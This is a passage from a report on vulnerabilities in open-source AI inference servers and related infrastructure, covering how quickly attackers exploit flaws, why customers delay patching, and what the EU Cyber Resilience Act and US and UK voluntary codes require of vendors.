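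Data from other honeypots is consistent with this, though the timings are less exact. Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction* reports that attackers tried to exploit a different LiteLLM flaw within days of its disclosure on 10 April. GreyNoise recorded 91,403 attack sessions on its Ollama honeypots between October 2025 and January 2026, so exposed servers attract attackers even without a newly published flaw.

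Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* found that attackers often start as soon as a flaw's fix appears in the project's code, before the flaw has a CVE number. Some attackers used another LiteLLM flaw, CVE-2026-42271, to install a cryptocurrency miner, then deleted its files and left it running in memory. CISA added that flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in June 2026.

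Unannounced fixes are risky in open-source software because anyone can read the changed code and work out what was wrong with the old version, but most customers never look at it. Attias's warning to Ollama was justified, because a fix that isn't marked as a security update can help attackers more than it helps customers.

### What AI changes

At Pwn2Own Berlin in 2026, a Trend Micro researcher asked some contestants how they had used AI, and all of them had used language models. Nearly everyone had used one for the paper that accompanies each exploit. Many had also used coding agents to look for flaws, and everyone reported a high rate of false alarms at that stage. Others used AI mainly to develop their exploits. The researcher considers speed the main advantage, since an agent can read a large codebase much faster than a person and is useful even when many of its leads are wrong.

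A contestant who follows a false lead wastes only their own time, but anyone who reports it to a project without checking it wastes the maintainers' time.

AI can also shorten the time from an advisory to an attack. Sysdig argues that a detailed advisory is a ready-made prompt for a language model to write an exploit. This is plausible, but neither honeypot record proves that the attacker used a language model. The best clue is that the LiteLLM attacker knew how the software's table names were spelled, which Clark attributes either to reading the source code or to help from a language model.

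The Trend Micro researcher expects the discovery of flaws to keep accelerating, and more reports could quickly overwhelm a small project. If r reports arrive each week and the maintainers can check c of them, the number waiting after t weeks is

backlog = (r − c) × t

When volunteers have little time for security, the quality of the reports they receive matters as much as the number. Suppose they have ten hours a week and need two hours to check each report, so they can check five a week. If eight arrive each week, 156 will be waiting after a year, and the volunteers will have had no time to repair anything. If each report came with a short test that reproduced the flaw, checking might take one hour, and the volunteers could check all eight with two hours a week left over.

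A proposed repair also helps, but somebody still has to review it. SGLang's maintainers had not merged CERT/CC's patch when the flaws became public. In August 2026, LMCache had 282 proposed changes waiting, according to Snyk, which still rated the project's maintenance as healthy. One fix still waiting in late October was for a weak hash function. OSV's *CVE-2026-10813* (2026) scores that flaw at only 1.1, so leaving it for later was reasonable, but a fix for a serious flaw can be delayed just as easily in a queue that long.

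For now, AI helps defenders more than attackers mainly when the same company can find a flaw, repair it and update the servers. The provider of a managed service can do all three, while NVIDIA can do only the first two for Triton. AI probably helps attackers more when the software is a volunteer project whose users run their own copies. An attacker needs one working exploit and no one's approval, but a repair protects a user only after a maintainer accepts it and the user installs it.

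This balance could improve for code that changes slowly, because defenders could eventually find and remove most of its flaws. But inference servers keep gaining features, and SGLang's image component added new pickle code months after the danger became public.

Small projects can still improve with little effort. They can have several people read the security address, so that a report doesn't depend on one volunteer. They can ask for a reproducing test with every report and handle reports that include one first. They can also announce which components they no longer maintain. Maintainers most lack time from engineers who know the code well enough to review a repair, and companies that earn money from the software are better placed to provide it.

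### Why customers delay updates

A customer who updates once a month waits about 15 days on average to install a new fix, far longer than the 12.5 hours Sysdig recorded. Wiz and Sysdig both advise against waiting for scheduled maintenance. Both companies sell security products, but the attack times support their advice for servers that face the internet.

Customers often have good technical reasons to delay an update. A new version of an inference server may drop an old option, format prompts differently or use different GPU code that alters some answers, so a company that has tested its leave assistant on one version has to test it again on the next. It also has to reload the model, and if its GPUs are all busy, it has to interrupt the service or rent more.

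Updates also depend on the GPU driver. Developers build each release for a particular version of NVIDIA's CUDA software, and a newer CUDA version can require a newer driver. All the containers on a machine share its driver, so updating the server in one container may mean interrupting and retesting the others.

Frequent releases like LiteLLM's make this harder. A company that needs two weeks to test a version would nearly always be testing an old one. The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 are also a reason to wait a few days before installing any new release.

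Sometimes the customer can't install the fix. Chainguard's *CGA-4vf3-ccf8-864f* describes an LMCache container in which Ray's package includes its own vulnerable copy of aiohttp, a library for web requests. Chainguard, which builds the container, was waiting for a fix from the original developers. A customer who updated aiohttp in the usual way would leave Ray's copy in place and might believe the problem was solved.

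### What helps customers update

A supported branch is an older release that continues to receive security fixes but no new features. Customers can install these fixes with little retesting because the model code and the required driver stay the same. The developers have to adapt and test each fix for the older code, so a small project might be able to maintain only one branch for six months. A company that sells a supported version can maintain a branch for longer.

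A few days before releasing a fix, the project announces the date and the flaw's severity but not the details, so customers can have staff ready and reserve spare GPUs. The developers have to keep the fix in a private copy of the code until that day, since attackers read public changes. They should also send the advisory to GitHub's global database when they release the fix. The advisory took about three days to get there for LMDeploy and almost four for LiteLLM.

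An advisory should name the affected feature as well as the version. Orca said that two of the SGLang flaws it reported don't affect servers that only handle text, so operators of those servers could update on their usual schedule. Red Hat likewise explained that its AI products don't run Chroma's vulnerable server by default. Without this information, a scanner that only compares version numbers would give all these customers an urgent warning.

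The most useful advisories also describe a protection that customers can apply before updating. In July, CERT/CC named the SGLang setting that turns off pickle for internal messages. For the LMDeploy flaw, Sysdig recommended limiting which addresses an inference server can contact and requiring a session token for requests to the cloud provider's credential service, since the flaw could not be used to obtain one. Operators can often make changes like these without testing the model again, and the changes also protect against later flaws of the same kind. Servers that strangers can reach need these protections on the day an advisory appears, and the update can follow once the operator has tested it.

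## What do laws and official guidance require?

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell AI infrastructure software in the European Union have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. From 11 December 2027 they must also ship safe defaults and supply security updates, normally for at least five years. Much of the software described so far falls outside the EU's design rules because its publishers give it away. The United States and Britain rely mainly on voluntary commitments.

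### Who counts as a manufacturer

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets the binding rules. It covers hardware and software that connects to a device or network and is supplied in the EU as part of a commercial activity, wherever the vendor is based. Inference servers, vector databases and gateways all connect to networks, so the Act covers them if they are supplied commercially in the EU.

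Most of the Act's duties fall on the manufacturer, the person or company that markets a product under its own name. A free product can still be commercial, for example if its publisher uses it to sell other services or requires users to provide personal data for advertising. Open-source software that earns its publisher no money is not commercial, regardless of how often it is updated or who funded its development.

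The European Commission published guidance on these terms on 27 July 2026. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the guidance lets a publisher of free software sell support, training or consultancy separately without becoming a manufacturer. However, the Act's preamble lists charging more than the actual costs for technical support among the signs of a commercial activity. A March draft of the guidance, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), resolves this by making the test whether customers have to pay to get the software itself. This reading is sensible, but the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

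Companies and foundations that sustain free software without selling it are "open-source software stewards" and have lighter duties. A steward must be a legal entity, not an individual, and the software it supports must be intended for commercial use, such as inclusion in other companies' products. Stewards must write a security policy, cooperate with the authorities and encourage developers to handle vulnerabilities properly, but the authorities can't fine them for breaking these rules.

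Stewards' duties begin on 11 December 2027, and how much a steward must then report depends on what it does. Under the draft guidance, a foundation must report exploited flaws if it employs developers to work on the project, but not if it only manages the project's brand and donations.

### How the Act treats hosted services

According to another law firm, Addleshaw Goddard, software that runs on a provider's machines and that customers only access remotely is not a product under the Act. A company that offers a language model only through a web page therefore has no manufacturer's duties for the inference server that runs the model.

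The exception is remote processing that a product needs in order to work. Suppose a company sells a desktop assistant that sends every question to the company's own inference server. The assistant can't answer without the server, so the server counts as part of the product and must meet the same requirements. If the assistant instead used a model service that another company had designed independently, that service would not count as part of the product.

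Cloud providers of medium size or larger have separate security duties under an earlier EU law, the NIS2 directive. The Cyber Resilience Act did not cover the service at NEAR AI, where an intruder broke in, if customers reached the company's models only over the web. Even when a server counts as part of a product, the Act doesn't regulate the rest of the manufacturer's network, and the intruder moved on to other internal systems.

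### What vendors must report now

The reporting duty covers vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The malicious LiteLLM packages of March 2026 would be a severe incident if something similar happened to a commercial product today, because attackers put harmful code into the product itself. The European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page gives these deadlines:

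| Report | Exploited vulnerability | Severe incident |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | Within 24 hours of becoming aware | Within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Full notification | Within 72 hours of becoming aware | Within 72 hours of becoming aware |
| Final report | Within 14 days of a fix or other remedy | Within a month of the full notification |

Suppose a vendor learns at 9 a.m. on 1 March that attackers are using a flaw in its gateway. It must send the early warning by 9 a.m. on 2 March and the full notification by 9 a.m. on 4 March. If it releases a fix on 10 March, the final report is due by 24 March. The vendor submits all three reports through one website, which passes them to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and explain how they can protect themselves.

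The time limit for reporting starts when the vendor's initial assessment gives it a reasonable degree of certainty that a flaw is being exploited. The reporting website opened on 11 September without a field for when the vendor became aware of the exploited flaw, according to *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an unofficial guide from cyberresilienceact.eu. Vendors therefore need their own records to show that they reported on time.

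The reporting duty applies to products already on the market and continues after a vendor stops supporting them. But it doesn't cover attacks that the vendor knew about before 11 September 2026, or serious flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. So a vendor could leave a published flaw unrepaired for months, as Chroma's developers did, without having to report it to anyone.

The NEAR AI break-in came two months after the reporting duty began, and it shows how attackers can exploit a flaw that no organisation has to report. NEAR AI ran SGLang but did not publish it, so it was not the manufacturer. Even if a company or foundation qualifies as SGLang's steward, it did not have to report the flaw, because stewards' duties had not yet begun. If only individuals maintain SGLang and they earn no money from it, they won't have to report such flaws after December 2027 either. A company that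 sells a product containing SGLang would have had to report the flaw only if attackers had exploited it in that company's own product.

### What products must do from December 2027

The Act's design requirements cover most of the vulnerability classes in this software. The examples below show which known problems each requirement addresses, though many of the projects named may not count as commercial products.

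| Requirement | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Secure default configuration | Ray clusters that run jobs for anyone unless the operator sets up a token |
| Protection against unauthorised access | KTransformers' scheduler, which accepted messages from strangers |
| Protection of data in transit | vLLM's unencrypted traffic between machines |
| Limited attack surface | SGLang's image component, which listened on every network interface |
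| Resistance to denial of service | LMDeploy's web address that let strangers exhaust its memory |
| No known exploitable vulnerabilities when supplied | Chroma's Python server, still without a fix in October 2026 |
| Contact address and disclosure policy | Reports to Chroma and Ollama that went unanswered |

How these requirements apply depends on a risk assessment, and a vendor can leave one out if it explains in its technical documents why it doesn't apply. A vendor could therefore argue, as Anyscale does for Ray, that customers should keep the software on a private network. But the vendor has to assess how people can reasonably be expected to use the product, not only how it wants them to. It would have difficulty calling exposure unforeseeable after researchers have found thousands of exposed servers. Orrick adds that vendors can't justify a remaining risk by pointing to their own risk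 tolerance or costs.

Vendors must fix vulnerabilities without delay and normally supply the fixes for free. Where technically feasible, they must release security fixes separately from new features, which would let a customer patch an inference server without having to test new features too. Once a fix is available, the vendor must publish what it repairs, but may delay publication when justified until users have had a chance to install the fix. For a commercial product, a delay as long as Ollama's 65 days would be hard to justify.

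Vendors must support each product for at least five years, unless people are likely to use it for less time. Before a customer buys, the vendor must state when support ends, giving at least the month and year. Five years is a long commitment for inference software, since most of the projects in Dong and colleagues' collection did not exist five years ago.

The Act lets vendors repair only the newest version of their software if customers can move to it for free, without paying to adapt their hardware or other software. Inference servers may often not meet this condition because a new version can require a newer GPU driver, so the vendor might have to keep repairing an older version too.

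A vendor also has to assess a product again after a "substantial modification", which is a change that raises the security risk in a way the vendor had not foreseen or alters what the product is for. SGLang's image and video component would probably have qualified if SGLang were a commercial product, because it added a new kind of input and a new network socket. Ordinary security fixes usually don't count, but Addleshaw Goddard notes that a fix can if, for instance, it adds an interface that outsiders can reach.

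Most vendors can carry out the assessment themselves. Hypervisors and container runtimes, which keep tenants apart, need a stricter assessment. Inference servers and vector databases are not on the list of products that need the stricter assessment. Vendors can normally show compliance by following an official European standard, but the EU had not formally recognised any standard for the Act by 27 July 2026.

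Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million, or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover for companies with a turnover above €600 million. Small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. Products already on the market in December 2027 are exempt from the design rules until someone substantially modifies them. Even then, according to Orrick, not every part of the product has to comply. The exemption may not last long for inference servers, because they gain new features so often.

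### Three cases

Volunteers who publish an inference engine free of charge, with no company or association behind it, have no duties under the Act, even if they accept donations that exceed their costs. If they reserve security updates for donors, however, they would become manufacturers, because the draft guidance treats such donations as a price. If they instead set up an association to sustain the project, and companies build products on the engine, the association would probably be a steward. As a steward, it would need a written security policy, which might settle who answers reports.

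A company that sells support for the engine could have any of three roles:

| What the company does | Its role under the Act |
|---|---|
| Helps customers install an engine that others publish | None, unless it substantially modifies the engine and supplies the result |
| Publishes the engine free of charge and sells optional support separately | Steward, if it also sustains the project |
| Sells a supported edition under its own name | Manufacturer of that edition, and steward of any free edition it publishes |

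A free edition can be exempt from the design requirements even if it is almost identical to the paid one. This is a serious gap for AI infrastructure. For example, self-hosted Qdrant requires no key by default, unlike the company's cloud service. If Qdrant's publisher is only the steward of the free database, the Act won't require it to change that default. It could be required to do so if the free program serves as a way to sell the cloud service. Under the draft guidance, a free VPN program that lets users buy access to extra servers is a commercial product.

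The third case is a firm that downloads the engine and runs it only for its own staff, as with the leave assistant. It supplies nothing to the market, so it is not a manufacturer, however much of the code it rewrites. Data protection law still covers the staff's personal data, and NIS2 applies if the firm works in a sector such as energy or health. If the firm starts selling the assistant to other companies, it becomes the manufacturer of the whole assistant and must check that the engine doesn't make the assistant unsafe.

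From December 2027, the law will require any newly marketed paid edition to come with safe defaults, a stated support period and free security fixes. If the firm chooses the free edition, it gets none of these promises and must secure and patch the software itself or accept the risk.

### Compensation for defective software

The EU's Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly covers software and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Each member state must write it into national law. According to the preamble to the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer can owe compensation under the directive without being at fault, including when its failure to supply security updates causes harm.

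Only individuals can claim for harm, although an insurer or heir can take over a claim. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property, except property used solely for work, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work. For example, an attacker might exploit a flaw in a paid desktop program for running models to delete the photographs on a family's computer. The family could claim the cost of recovering them if they prove that the program was defective and that the defect caused the loss. Courts can presume some of this in technically difficult cases.

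The directive would not cover most of the harm described so far. It gives a company no claim for stolen cloud keys, leaked model weights or GPU time lost to cryptocurrency miners. An employee whose prompts leaked would have no claim under it for the loss of privacy alone, though data protection law might help.

The directive exempts open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable if a defect in the software causes harm, and the injured person can't claim against the volunteers who wrote it. Unlike the Cyber Resilience Act, the directive treats software supplied as an online service as a product.

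### The American pledge and the end of compulsory attestation

CISA's pledge, which it launched in May 2024, asks companies that sell software to businesses to make a good-faith effort towards seven goals, which Industrial Cyber's *68 software manufacturers commit to CISA’s Secure by Design pledge* lists:

- wider use of multi-factor login
- fewer default passwords
- fewer vulnerabilities of whole classes
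- more customers installing security patches
- a published policy for reporting vulnerabilities
- openness about vulnerabilities in CVE records
- better evidence for customers investigating an intrusion

The goal on vulnerability classes would suit a project that wanted to remove pickle from all its internal channels. The goal on default passwords fits this software less well, because the usual problem is a server that ships with no password.

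The pledge began with 68 companies, and CISA said they would work towards measurable progress within a year. By June 2026, 367 had signed, according to Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* (2026). ITPro's *Software vendors are flocking to CISA's Secure by Design Pledge* lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and IBM among the first signers. IBM owns Red Hat, whose AI products include vLLM. An earlier edition of CISA's *Secure by Design Pledge Signers*, with 267 companies, lists Chainguard, which builds the LMCache container mentioned earlier, but not Anyscale or Chroma, though either may have joined since.

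There is little evidence that the pledge has made products safer. Signers report on their own progress, and CISA's *Secure by Design Progress Reports* page says the agency doesn't endorse the companies or products listed. Companies that were already improving may also have been the most willing to sign. A fair test would compare signers' default settings and repair times, before and after the pledge, with those of similar companies that didn't sign. As Government Technology points out, CISA can't compel signers to keep their promises. It hopes public pressure will push them to do so.

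US government purchasing rules once came closer to making secure development mandatory. In 2022, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told federal agencies to obtain a signed statement, or attestation, from software vendors that they followed secure development practices based on NIST's framework. President Biden ordered stricter checks in January 2025, and President Trump removed them that June. In January 2026, OMB memorandum M-26-05 withdrew the original requirement too. Each agency now decides what evidence it needs and may still ask for the attestation.

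Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who helped build and lead CISA's programme, left the agency in spring 2025. The programme has continued and its pledge stayed open, growing from 267 signers on an earlier list to at least 367 by June 2026.

### Britain's voluntary codes

The British government published a code of practice on the cyber security of AI in January 2025. Its 13 principles run from design to the disposal of old models and data, with separate tasks for developers and for "system operators", the organisations that run AI systems. Developers should model threats, secure their supply chain, test before release and provide updates. Operators should control access to models and data, keep logs and watch for unusual behaviour.

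The firm with the internal leave assistant is a system operator, so the British code applies to it, although the Cyber Resilience Act does not. The maker of a general inference engine is harder to place under the code, which defines a "developer" as someone who creates or adapts an AI model or system. An engine is a component of such a system, and the code covers components mainly through the checks that developers and operators should make on what they use.

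ETSI, a European standards organisation, turned the code into a technical specification (TS 104 223) in 2025 and then into a European standard (EN 304 223). The standard is voluntary. Companies anywhere can adopt it or write it into contracts, but following it doesn't by itself prove compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act.

A second British code, published in May 2025, fits makers of inference servers and vector databases better because it addresses software vendors in general. Its 14 principles cover secure design, protection of the build process, updates and communication with customers. Vendors should protect the systems on which they build releases; LiteLLM's developers suspect that attackers got in through theirs. Vendors should also give customers at least a year's notice before ending support. If Chroma's developers had decided to abandon the Python server, even short notice would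 have helped their customers.

### The case for binding duties

Customers can't easily judge how secure AI infrastructure software is. CISA hopes to create demand for safer products by giving buyers questions to ask their vendors. But few buyers would think to ask whether an internal socket accepts pickle data, and the vendor may not know the answer. A legal minimum for security protects even customers who never ask, and it stops vendors from gaining an advantage by skipping security work.

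Ray's slow move towards requiring a login by default is good evidence that voluntary improvement can take years. Opponents of regulation can fairly reply that Anyscale changed the default before any law required it. But the EU had adopted the Cyber Resilience Act in October 2024, so the prospect of legal duties may have contributed.

Many vendors are unfamiliar with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). daily.dev's *CRA Compliance* summarises a 2026 report that put the figure at 66% of the software ecosystem, up from 62% a year earlier, and at 72% in North America. Unless awareness improves, many companies will miss the Act's deadlines. Its main requirements don't apply until December 2027, so it is too early to say whether they reduce the number of flaws.

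Compliance work could also take engineers away from repairs. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, warned the Commission that routine security fixes could create disproportionate burdens, and says the final guidance reduces that risk. New features still create a burden, because a commercial vendor that released new versions as often as LiteLLM would have to check each one for changes that require a new assessment. Some of that work is the purpose of the law, because several of the flaws in SGLang appeared in new features.

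### The case for voluntary duties

Voluntary guidance can reach volunteer developers without threatening them with fines. If individuals could be fined for publishing free code, some would stop, and companies would lose software they depend on. The EU accepted much of this argument. Mike Milinkovich, head of the open-source Eclipse Foundation, said he was broadly pleased with the result, according to TechRadar's *Open source foundations unite on common standards for EU’s Cyber Resilience Act*.

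Companies also do valuable security work that no law requires, such as NVIDIA's audit before Pwn2Own and Google's use of Rust in Android. Both companies had money, security staff and a strong interest in avoiding embarrassment. But public criticism did not lead Chroma's developers to repair their Python server. Voluntary commitments seem to work best for vendors who already want to improve.

Laws should bind the companies that earn money from the software, and should help volunteers rather than punish them. The EU's law comes close, but it is too lenient on companies that publish a free edition with unsafe defaults and earn their money from a hosted version. These companies already know how to provide the protection, so requiring a key in the free edition would take them little work.

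Binding duties on companies could also help volunteers indirectly. From December 2027, a manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must report it to the maintainers, repair it in its own product and share any fix it has written. In the report that daily.dev summarises, 51% of manufacturers passively relied on the original projects for security fixes. Companies that kept private modified copies spent an average of $258,000 on labour per release cycle, which gives them a financial reason to contribute their changes. More contributions would help projects that lack engineers, but somebody still has to review them, and projects such as LMCache already have long review queues.
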